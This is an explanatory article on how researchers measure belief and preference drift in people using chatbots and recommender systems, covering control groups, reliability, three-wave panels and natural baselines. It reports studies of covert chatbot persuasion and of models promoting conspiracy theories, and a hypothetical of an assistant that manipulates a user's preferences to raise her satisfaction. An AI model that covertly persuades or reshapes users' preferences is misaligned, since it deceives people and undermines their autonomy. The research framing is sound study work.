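# How fast human beliefs and preferences change during long AI interactions, and how this is measured

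## What is belief or preference drift, and how is its speed expressed?

Belief or preference drift is change over time in what a person believes or prefers, in either direction and for any reason. A voter who grows more supportive of a new tax over a year has drifted, whether the cause was a pay rise, a neighbour, a newspaper or a chatbot. Drift has become a practical concern because many people now talk to AI chatbots for months and let automated systems pick much of what they read and watch. Natural drift is the change that would have happened without the AI system under study, and induced drift is the extra change the system causes. A drift rate expresses either one per unit of exposure or time, for example in points per conversation.

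### Beliefs, attitudes and preferences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind use "belief" for the state of taking something to be true. The believer need not be thinking about it at the time. Psychologists usually treat belief as a matter of degree. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a belief as the perceived likelihood that an object has some attribute, such as the likelihood that Coca-Cola is sweet. Surveys can measure this by asking respondents how likely a claim is to be true, with answers such as 70 out of 100.

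*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) uses "attitude" to mean a person's general evaluation of something, such as a candidate, a painting or a workplace rule. The evaluation can be positive, negative, neutral or mixed. A preference is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone can have a favourable attitude to both tea and coffee and still prefer tea.

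These differences affect what a measured change means. Albarracin and colleagues note that outside evidence can confirm or refute at least some beliefs, whereas most political, aesthetic and consumer evaluations vary with the person judging. So researchers can sometimes establish that a drift in belief made people more accurate, but they rarely have a similar standard for a drift in taste. A preference can also change because a belief did. For example, a buyer who learns that a car pollutes more than they had thought may choose a different one even though their values haven't changed. Researchers can't tell from a survey that records only the choice of car whether the buyer's beliefs or values changed.

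People store some attitudes in memory and work others out on the spot from whatever information is salient at that moment. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes and retrieve them later, though some researchers hold that people construct them afresh each time. If a respondent is working out an answer on the spot, a chatbot that has just supplied three good arguments may well change that answer but have little effect on the one given a week later.

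### What people say and what they choose

Researchers learn about preferences by asking people (stated preference) or by watching what they choose (revealed preference). *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes known weaknesses of both methods: people may misreport what they want, the wording of a question influences the answer, and people do not always choose rationally. What people say can also differ widely from what they do. Tormala and Rucker recount a 1934 study by Richard LaPiere in which American hotel and restaurant proprietors reported far more negative attitudes to serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when the couple arrived.

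Choices can also mislead us about what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants a refill, while the guest hopes someone will move the bowl out of reach. Online platforms can make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a sign of what users want. More clicks on a topic alone are therefore weak evidence that anyone's tastes have changed.

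Platform data also depend on what the platform showed people. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) separated stated interests, logged recommendations and clicks in six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The day's recommendation list contained the clicked article in 11.29% of cases, compared with 9.13% for a chance baseline. Many clicks came through other routes in the app, including headline modules, search and notifications. A reader whose clicks shift towards sport may like sport more than before, or may have seen more sports headlines.

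Behaviour can change while measured beliefs stay mostly the same. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of the roughly 4,000 American respondents talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts changed little, so a questionnaire about those alone would have missed the main effect.

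### The two kinds of system

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot's replies draw on the conversation so far, but a new session ordinarily starts without that material. Cross-session memory is a feature that saves facts or summaries from earlier sessions and makes them available to the chatbot in later ones, so that it can adapt to views the user expressed weeks ago. Even without this feature, the user remembers earlier sessions, and any change in the user's opinion carries over.

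The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a recommendation system as a fully or partially automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or prioritise it, including in search results. Such a system influences people through the items it shows them, while a chatbot can answer one person's particular objection. Studies of chatbots therefore tend to count conversations, while studies of feeds tend to count days or items.

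### Induced drift is a difference between two changes

Nobody can live through the same month twice, once with a chatbot and once without. Researchers fill in the missing history with a control group, whose members they assign at random to no AI system, an unmodified one or a neutral conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the control group's change is an estimate of what the exposed group would have done anyway. Then:

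induced drift = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (control group after − control group before)

In a hypothetical study, two groups rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and one group talks with a persuasive chatbot.

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | 51.5 |
| Induced drift | – | 7 | 2.5 |

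The exposed group rose by 8 points and the control group by 1, so the conversation induced a rise of 7 points. A month later, the exposed group was 4 points above its starting level and the control group was 1.5 above, which leaves 2.5 points of induced drift. Retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at the follow-up, is 2.5 divided by 7, or 36%. Without a control group, the effect would appear to fall from 8 points to 4, a retention of 50%. That figure is too high because natural drift continued in the same direction.

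The amount of induced drift depends on what the control group does. A further group might chat with a neutral AI about gardening and go from 50 to 53, perhaps because talking to any chatbot makes people a little more agreeable. Another might read a newspaper article in favour of the policy and go from 50 to 56. The persuasive chatbot's 8-point rise then yields 5 points of induced drift relative to the neutral chatbot and 2 relative to the article, and each figure is correct for its own comparison.

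*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the hidden arguments. It cannot measure the effect of eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, because any such effect is present in every group and cancels out.

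Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, over 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and it was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations. This comparison is useful to a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff, but the difference between AI and humans doesn't show how far listeners' views moved. It would be zero if both were equally persuasive, even if both had changed their listeners' views a lot.

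Gorodnichenko and Heil randomly assigned people to receive information about past inflation, the AI conversation, both or neither. This lets them estimate the effect of the conversation alone (conversation against neither) and what it adds for people who already have the facts (both against information only), and these estimates may differ.

For recommendation systems, the "no AI" condition is hard to define because a platform has to show its items in some order. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would ideally have compared users with people who had access to all content and full control over how their own preferences evolved. No such people exist, so they used simulated users who receive random recommendations and called the resulting change natural. This baseline removes the algorithm's choices but not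 any effect of the feed itself, so someone who never opened the app might have drifted differently.

### Units, and the trouble with dividing by time

A percentage point (pp) can mean either one point on a 0 to 100 scale or one person in a hundred. The two measures can give very different results for the same change in opinion. If everyone's support rises 7 points, from 47 to 54, most people might switch from no to yes on a yes-or-no question, while the same rise from 20 to 27 might not change anyone's answer.

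To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out people's answers are. With an SD of 25 points, the 7-point effect in the example is 0.28 SD. In a group whose members agree more to begin with, the SD might be 14, and the same 7 points would be 0.5 SD. An effect can therefore be larger in SD because the participants' answers were more alike, even if they didn't change their minds any more.

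Kalla reports results in both standard deviations (SD) and percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy item. A single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The overt effect is about 11 times the covert one in SD but 21 times in percentage points, and rounding only partly explains the difference.

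An effect measured only at the end of a study doesn't show how fast attitudes changed along the way. Dividing the covert effect by eight weeks gives about 0.004 SD per week, but attitudes may have moved in the first two weeks and then stopped. The chatbot also argued only when the topic arose, so a weekly figure mixes how persuasive its arguments were with how often people brought up economic policy. For the overt conversation, a weekly rate is meaningless because it depends on the period chosen. The 0.36 SD effect is 0.045 SD per week if spread over the eight weeks of the experiment, but about 2.5 SD per week if treated as one day's change and multiplied by seven. The second rate would move an average person past almost everyone else in the population within days.

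The worked example has the same problem. Opinion jumped by 7 points right after the conversation and was only 2.5 points above its starting level a month later. A researcher who measured only at one month might report a drift of 2.5 points per month, which would wrongly suggest a slow climb. Rates per conversation rest on a similar assumption, that the tenth conversation changes opinion as much as the first. It is safer to state the dose and the date along with the effect ("7 points right after one conversation, 2.5 a month later") and to give a rate only where researchers have measured people at several doses or several dates.

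### Averages, individuals and harm

An average shift of 7 points can mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in five moved by 35 and the rest did not move. If half the group moves up by 10 and half moves down by 10, the average shift is zero and the headline result is "no effect", even though the group is more divided than before. Researchers look for these patterns by comparing the spread of answers in the exposed and control groups, because measurement noise also makes individual scores vary.

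*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise or lower average belief. Arguing against the theory did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing for it, but it did produce more large individual changes. Drift can also make people's preferences more alike. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that had learned to maximise long-run engagement drove users towards similar tastes, while the tastes of users who received random recommendations stayed more varied.

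These calculations don't show whether a change is bad. Induced drift includes both giving up a false belief after seeing good evidence and being talked into one by a chatbot. When Costello and colleagues followed the promotion of a conspiracy theory with corrections, the corrections reversed the effect, and that reversal was also induced drift. Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to whether a change was bad, since those whom the model had argued towards the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than the others did.

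Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, looks instead at the method of influence, and separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. This distinction helps with beliefs, but a before-and-after score doesn't show which of the two took place. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues treated natural drift as a rough safe zone and flagged large departures from it for investigation. They accept that this rule will also flag harmless changes. Natural drift can itself be for the worse, as when someone left alone slides further into a conspiracy theory.

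Preference drift is harder to evaluate than belief drift because the person who would judge the change is the person who has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health until she is content with fast food. She now approves of the outcome, though she would have been horrified by it before. A survey could measure precisely how far her tastes moved without settling whether her earlier or later preferences should be used to judge if the assistant had served her.

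## How is real change told apart from measurement noise?

Someone who rates a policy 60 out of 100 today and 68 next week may not have changed their mind. They may have thought of a different example the second time, read the question less carefully, or had no strong reason to pick 60 over 68. Survey researchers call this random variation "measurement error". A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. It ranges from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error).

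Opinion questions are much less reliable than factual ones. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) examined 265 items from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American households, using answers from people surveyed in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.918 for facts and 0.658 for attitudes. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) found a similar gap across seven countries, with reliability of about 0.94 for facts and 0.77 for people's assessments of their own health, finances, work and lives. The ratings that users give in recommendation systems are also noisy, and *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) evaluated that noise.

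Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.65 and its answers have an SD of 25 points. Two answers from a person whose opinion has stayed the same will differ by about 17 points on average, more than twice the 7-point effect in the earlier worked example. These errors mostly cancel in a group average, and with 1,000 people they typically shift the average change by only about half a point. A researcher can therefore measure a group's average change quite precisely and still know little about how any one member changed.

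### The three-wave method

Asking the same people twice doesn't show how much of the difference between their answers is error. The two sets of answers might have a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. That could happen because the question is noisy and nobody's opinion changed, or because the question measures opinion without error and many people changed their minds. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how asking a third time can separate these possibilities.

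Error lowers the correlation between any two waves equally, however far apart they are, whereas real changes add up over time. If there is only noise, waves 1 and 3 correlate as strongly as neighbouring waves do. If opinions really change, they correlate less. Write R for reliability, s12 for the correlation between people's true opinions in waves 1 and 2, and s23 for the same correlation in waves 2 and 3. The observed correlations are then:

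r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Solving these gives:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

true stability from wave 1 to wave 2 = r13 / r23

Here is what follows when r12 and r23 are both 0.60:

| r13 | Reliability | True stability, wave 1 to 2 | Source of the apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | All noise |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 | Mostly noise |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | All real |

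In the middle row, error accounts for about 86% of the variation in how much people's answers changed between waves 1 and 2. A researcher with only those two waves would see a correlation of 0.60 and might conclude that opinions were changing.

Hout and Hastings set out the assumptions behind these formulas. Errors must be unrelated to people's true opinions and to their errors in other waves. Someone who remembers and repeats an earlier answer violates this assumption and makes the question look more reliable than it is. Opinions in wave 1 can affect those in wave 3 only through opinions in wave 2. Reliability must be the same in all three waves.

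In 1970 David and James Wiley replaced the assumption of constant reliability. Reliability depends on how widely true opinions are spread as well as on the amount of error, so it rises when a population becomes more divided, even if the question is as noisy as before. The Wileys assumed that the variance of the errors (their SD squared) stays constant instead. They also used covariances, which keep the original units that correlations discard. With V for variance and C for covariance, the calculation that Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, works through comes down to:

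error variance = V2 − C12 × C23 / C13

reliability in any wave = 1 − error variance / that wave's variance

If the error variance stays at 219 while the SD of the answers grows from 25 to 30 points, reliability rises from 0.65 to 0.76. Both models give the same figure for the middle wave. Hout and Hastings also report the methodologist Duane Alwin's objection that, in the Wileys' model, a change in the spread of opinion can appear as a change in reliability. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot is driving its users' opinions apart should probably check whether the conclusion holds under both models.

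The estimates can be very imprecise. In the middle row of the table, a sample of 300 people could easily produce an r13 between 0.47 and 0.63. If the other two correlations stayed the same, reliability would range from 0.77 down to 0.57. Valera got a stability above 1 from 30 students' answers about the environment, and Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10.0 for one question. Both results are impossible, because neither measure can exceed 1. Even with 341,506 respondents, Antoun and Cernat had to rerun 49 of their 291 models because those models failed to reach a solution or gave negative variances. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small violations of the assumption about how opinions change can also bias the results a lot.

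A chatbot might well cause such a violation. If a conversation just before wave 2 changes some people's minds and the effect fades by wave 3, their wave 3 opinions will be closer to those from wave 1 than to those from wave 2. The formula then counts a real but temporary change as error. The method also cannot detect a shift that everyone shares, because all three correlations stay the same if every answer rises by, for example, 7 points. The method is useful for estimating how noisy a question is and how much people change relative to one another, but measuring an average effect requires a control group.

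Researchers can also reduce noise by averaging several questions. Three questions with a reliability of 0.65 each, and unrelated errors, have a combined reliability of 0.85. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used a three-question measure of this kind in an experiment where 1,500 British adults each talked with a persuasive chatbot about a policy.

### Other things that can pass for an AI effect

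Studies often recruit people with extreme views. Some of them gave an extreme answer partly by chance and will give a milder one next time. If the population average is 50 and reliability is 0.65, people who scored 80 will average about 70 when asked again (50 + 0.65 × 30), even if nothing has persuaded them. This is regression to the mean. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability*, list such artifacts among the consequences of an unreliable test. A control group selected with the same cut-off will show the same fall on average, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes the problem. Without a control group, researchers can at least use one set of answers to select people and another as the baseline.

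Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. These demand effects seem to be small in online surveys. *Demand effects in survey experiments* reports tests with over 12,000 participants in which revealing the researchers' intent did not alter the results. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) also concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design can normally deal with them. A World Bank blog post describes the usual precautions, such as having different people run the survey and the programme under study, and recording what participants do as well as what they say. Researchers can also tell some participants the hypothesis and see how far their answers shift, which gives a rough limit on the bias.

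A chatbot may persuade people less when they know what it is meant to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot raised support for its assigned policy by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure, but by 6.3 points among people who had read its instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal. If many participants in a trial work out that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, the trial may understate the chatbot's effect on unsuspecting users. Guessing can therefore bias a result in either direction, depending on whether participants guess the researchers' aim or the chatbot's.

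Dropout is a bigger problem in long studies than in short ones. Suppose a chatbot moves half its users by 10 points and the rest by 0, for an average effect of 5. If 40% of the unmoved users quit, the average among those who remain is 6.25. Researchers should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Comparing dropout rates between groups also helps. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this and found no difference. Even when the rates are equal, different kinds of people may have left each group, so researchers also need to compare the baseline answers of those who left. If many answers are missing, researchers can fill the gaps with the highest and lowest plausible values and report the range of results.

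Answering a question can itself change later answers. A person who has just rated a tax policy may start reading about it, or may stick to the first rating to seem consistent. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of such effects for at least some GSS questions. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on each of three American samples, with a total of 13,163 people, and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. Estimated effects were smaller with two answers in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies because the gain in precision usually outweighs this bias. Researchers can check for the bias by skipping the baseline question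 for a random part of both the exposed and control groups.

News can change people's opinions during a chatbot trial. Hout and Hastings note that the 2007–09 recession and Barack Obama's election may have made answers less stable between their survey waves. Subtracting the control group's change from the chatbot group's change removes the effect of news, as long as both groups answer on the same dates. This works less well if the chatbot alters how people respond to the news, for instance by discussing it with them every evening. The trial then measures the chatbot's effect during one month, and only repeating it at another time can show whether the result is general.

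### Trials, chat logs and simulated users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of studying long-term chatbot use: randomised trials, field studies and simulated users. Only randomised trials can show directly that a chatbot caused a change in people. In these trials, researchers can also control how the chatbot behaves, for example by making it flatter only some users, and give everyone established questionnaires at fixed dates. But most last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know their conversations are being logged. Those willing to sign up may also differ from ordinary users.

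Field studies follow people who use chatbots for their own purposes, sometimes for much longer than a trial lasts. Researchers may ask participants to keep diaries or may analyse large collections of chat logs. These studies can show what people talk about and how that changes, across far more topics and users than a trial, but they can't easily show why it changes. If heavy users of a chatbot become more hostile to immigration, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who were already moving that way may have used it more. Companies hold most of the logs, and privacy limits what outsiders can see.

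Simulated users are usually language models that play people with assigned characteristics. They let researchers test conversations that would be unethical to try on humans, such as encouraging a delusion for months. Mitchell and colleagues note that these simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods, can reproduce stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data. A more basic problem for measuring drift rates is that the simulator determines how fast a simulated person changes their mind, so that speed has to be checked against real people before it can be used as evidence about them. Simulations are more useful for estimating what would happen if people changed at a given speed.

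Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining these approaches. A company could, for example, turn on cross-session memory for a random subset of ordinary users and survey a sample of them for a year. This would keep much of a field study's realism and allow a causal comparison, but it would need the users' consent and the company's cooperation.

Chat logs rarely contain answers to survey questions, so researchers increasingly use models to infer people's attitudes or state of mind from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues regard the resulting scores as weak, context-specific approximations unless researchers have validated them. A user who never mentions feeling lonely may still be lonely. People also write for many reasons, so a student who asks for help with a speech against a wealth tax may support the tax, and a user who starts to borrow the chatbot's phrases may not have adopted its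 opinions. Timing also matters, because ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more serious problem.

To validate a text-based score, researchers can give questionnaires to some of the same users at several dates. The score has to distinguish supporters of a policy from opponents and also rise when a given person's support rises, which is much harder. It has to track these changes equally well for heavy and light users of the chatbot, because otherwise a change in writing style could be mistaken for a change in opinion.

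### Why slow drift is hard to detect

Small effects need very large samples. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. With the conventional 5% limit on false alarms and two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A baseline answer reduces the number, since researchers can use it to predict each person's final answer and look for an effect in what is left over. If baseline and final answers have a correlation of r, the required sample shrinks by a factor of 1 − r².

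| Effect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |

The top and bottom rows are close to the overt and covert effects in Kalla's eight-week trial. An effect of 0.03 SD is small, but if it came from one month of use and kept growing at the same pace, it would reach 0.36 SD in a year.

A correlation of 0.8 between baseline and follow-up answers is hard to get from a single opinion question. The correlation is the question's reliability multiplied by the true stability of opinion, so a question with a reliability of 0.65 can't produce a correlation above 0.65, even if nobody changes their mind. At that correlation, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 10,100 people per group. Longer studies lower the correlation further because opinions also change for reasons unrelated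 to the chatbot. This makes the baseline less useful in the studies needed to detect slow effects.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had about 500 people per group. With r at 0.8, a trial of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.11 SD or more, so a statistically non-significant result is compatible with quite a lot of slow drift. Researchers learn more if, before the study, they choose the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether the data rule it out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for a label telling people that they were talking to an AI. They set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. The estimated difference from having no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so any effect of the label was small.

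### Changes in spread

If a chatbot moves people in opposite directions, their changes can cancel out in the average but still increase the standard deviation (SD) of the changes from before to after. In the control group, this SD reflects noise and natural drift. If the SD is larger in the exposed group, the chatbot probably affected some people differently from others. Jordan and colleagues used this measure in an experiment where some people were told which party supported a policy on importing prescription drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, this information increased the SD of changes by 0.058 among strong partisans and by 0.031 among independents who leaned towards a party.

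Noise makes it hard to see whether people respond differently to a chatbot. Suppose a measure has a reliability of 0.65 and answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points. In a control group whose true views stay the same, measured changes will still have an SD of about 21 points. If a chatbot moves half the exposed group up by 10 points and half down by 10, the SD of changes in that group rises only to about 23. Detecting that difference in SD with 80% power takes roughly 750 people per group, compared with about 100 to detect an average shift of 10 points without a baseline measurement.

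A wider spread can also come from extra noise. A confusing conversation might leave people less sure what they think, making their answers more erratic without shifting them in a consistent direction. A second follow-up a few days later can help tell the two apart, because people who really moved will tend to give similar answers again. Researchers can also state in advance which way they expect each group to move, such as supporters up and opponents down, and test for that. They need to be careful with people near the ends of the scale, since someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to rise.

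### Measuring how an effect fades

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbot conversations and treats the effects measured straight afterwards as upper bounds on lasting change, partly because people may still be responding to the conversation itself. A single later follow-up shows whether some of the effect remains, but not how it faded. In the earlier worked example, the chatbot's effect was 7 points right after the conversation and 2.5 points a month later. At least three different histories fit those two figures:

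| Pattern | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same number of points each day until it reaches zero | 6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Loses the same share of what remains each day | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Drops within days, then stays level | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the first two patterns, the conversation hardly matters after three months, but under the third, its effect could be permanent. A curve defined by its starting height, speed of decline and final level has three unknowns, so researchers need at least three measurements after the conversation to fit it and a fourth to check the fit.

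Each follow-up also needs enough people to measure what is left of the effect. Detecting a 2.5-point effect takes about eight times as many participants as detecting a 7-point effect, and by then some have dropped out. A study large enough to find the immediate effect may therefore find nothing significant a month later, even though a third of the effect remains. Frequent follow-ups can also influence the answers by reminding people of the conversation. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to a single follow-up date, but they then need to recruit more people.

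## How fast do opinions and tastes change without AI?

On most political questions, few adults permanently change their minds in any two-year period, even though many give a different answer when asked again. Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at interviews with the same people six months apart and found that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what these unstable answers mean.

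### Missing opinions or vague questions?

The political scientist Philip Converse studied American voters who had answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. People's first and second answers were equally good predictors of their third. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have been the better predictor.

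Converse concluded in 1964 that some people had firm opinions on an issue while others had none and answered more or less at random. This account almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. On other issues, a small third group seemed to have really changed their views.

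Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, applied a model of measurement error to Converse's results and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions. Someone who has always wanted slightly more public housing might agree with a loosely worded statement one year and disagree two years later. Converse had some evidence against this explanation, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it. The questions seemed clear enough to those who cared about the issue. But Achen found only slight differences between respondents in how well they understood the questions. He also noted that Converse had to revise the questions for members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

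On either account, most of the instability isn't lasting change. If Converse was right, a persuasive chatbot would often be giving an opinion to someone who had none, whereas if Achen was right, it would usually have to move someone away from a view they already held.

### Lasting change is rare over two years

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two models of how people change. In the "active updating" model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it in response to what has happened since, so changes persist. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed tendency, and events change their answers only temporarily.

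They tested these models on 183 items from the General Social Survey (GSS), covering subjects such as politics, race, gender, religion and social life. The data came from three panels between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed the same adults three times at two-year intervals. For each item they estimated:

expected answer in wave 3 = α + β × [φ × answer in wave 2 + (1 − φ) × answer in wave 1]

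Here α is a constant, β measures how well earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally useful for predicting the third, as in Converse's data, and people appear to have settled dispositions. If φ is close to 1, changes between the first two waves lasted. This model tests whether real changes carry over from one wave to the next, which Heise's three-wave method assumes.

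For 75 items, about 40% of the total, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. On a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between waves 1 and 2. If all of these changes had been temporary or due to error, about 129 of them would have given their new answer again in wave 3, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. By the same measure, the rate of lasting change was below 1% for most items and did not exceed 5% for any.

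These percentages are probably somewhat low, because the expected 129 would have included some people who had changed for good. If everyone else who switched had an even chance of switching back, about 37 people made a lasting change, or 1.6% of the sample, which is still far fewer than the 11% who gave a different answer in wave 2.

The model can also miss real change because measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5 and a shift that moves everyone equally ends up in α. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and argues that the case for stability conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. Few people will marry, have a first child or retire during any one four-year GSS panel, so the GSS panels may miss much of this change.

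Some kinds of change were more likely to last. People who switched political party tended to stay with their new party, whereas changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves tended to reverse. Changes in churchgoing and socialising in bars were also relatively persistent. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to maintain these changes, since someone who starts going to church makes friends there.

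### Generations, ageing and events

American support for same-sex marriage has changed unusually fast. Gallup polls recorded 27% support in 1996 and 71% in 2022 and 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Support rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points per year between 1996 and 2022. By May 2026 it had fallen to 65% (Gallup, 2026), a loss of 2 points per year since 2023. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) gives the latest poll's margin of error as 4 points. If the 2023 poll had a similar margin, the 6-point fall is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Fortune attributes most of the decline to Republicans, of whom 37% now support same-sex marriage.

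Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. If 2% of adults died each year and the same number of 18-year-olds replaced them, this 26-point gap would raise support by about 0.5 points per year. Replacement alone could produce a rise of 1.7 points per year only if the newcomers were 85 points more favourable than the people they replaced, so many Americans must have changed their minds.

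Kiley and Vaisey's results agree with this. All six of their items on gay rights showed lasting change within individuals, during years when President Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in recent years, but the panel data suggest this was mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. A national trend is therefore weak evidence of how easily individuals can be persuaded.

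Events can also change answers by changing what a question refers to. φ for confidence in the leadership of the executive branch was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, in which Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves, but 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People in the earlier panel may have judged both presidents by the same standards.

Age affects how fast some opinions change. Of the 108 items with some evidence of lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older adults, and in most of these the younger group changed more. Political ideology and trust in other people showed no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. Older adults changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until later in life. A chatbot trial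 on students may therefore need a different baseline from one on retired people.

### Values and attitudes to risk

Basic values are broad priorities such as security, independence, status or the welfare of others. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 adults for three years and found that these values were highly stable. Older people cared more about tradition and the welfare of others, and younger people more about status and independence, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that values change slowly throughout life. Younger adults' values may be less settled. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people who were 20 to 28 years old at the start. The average correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.69 over the first four years and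 0.77 over the next four.

Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) corrects older data on values for measurement error. It estimates a stability of 0.96 to 0.99 over one year and 0.68 to 0.90 over ten, depending on the value. These correlations can be turned into an amount of change. If answers follow a bell curve whose spread stays the same, and s is the stability, then:

average individual change in SD, up or down = 0.80 × √(2 × (1 − s))

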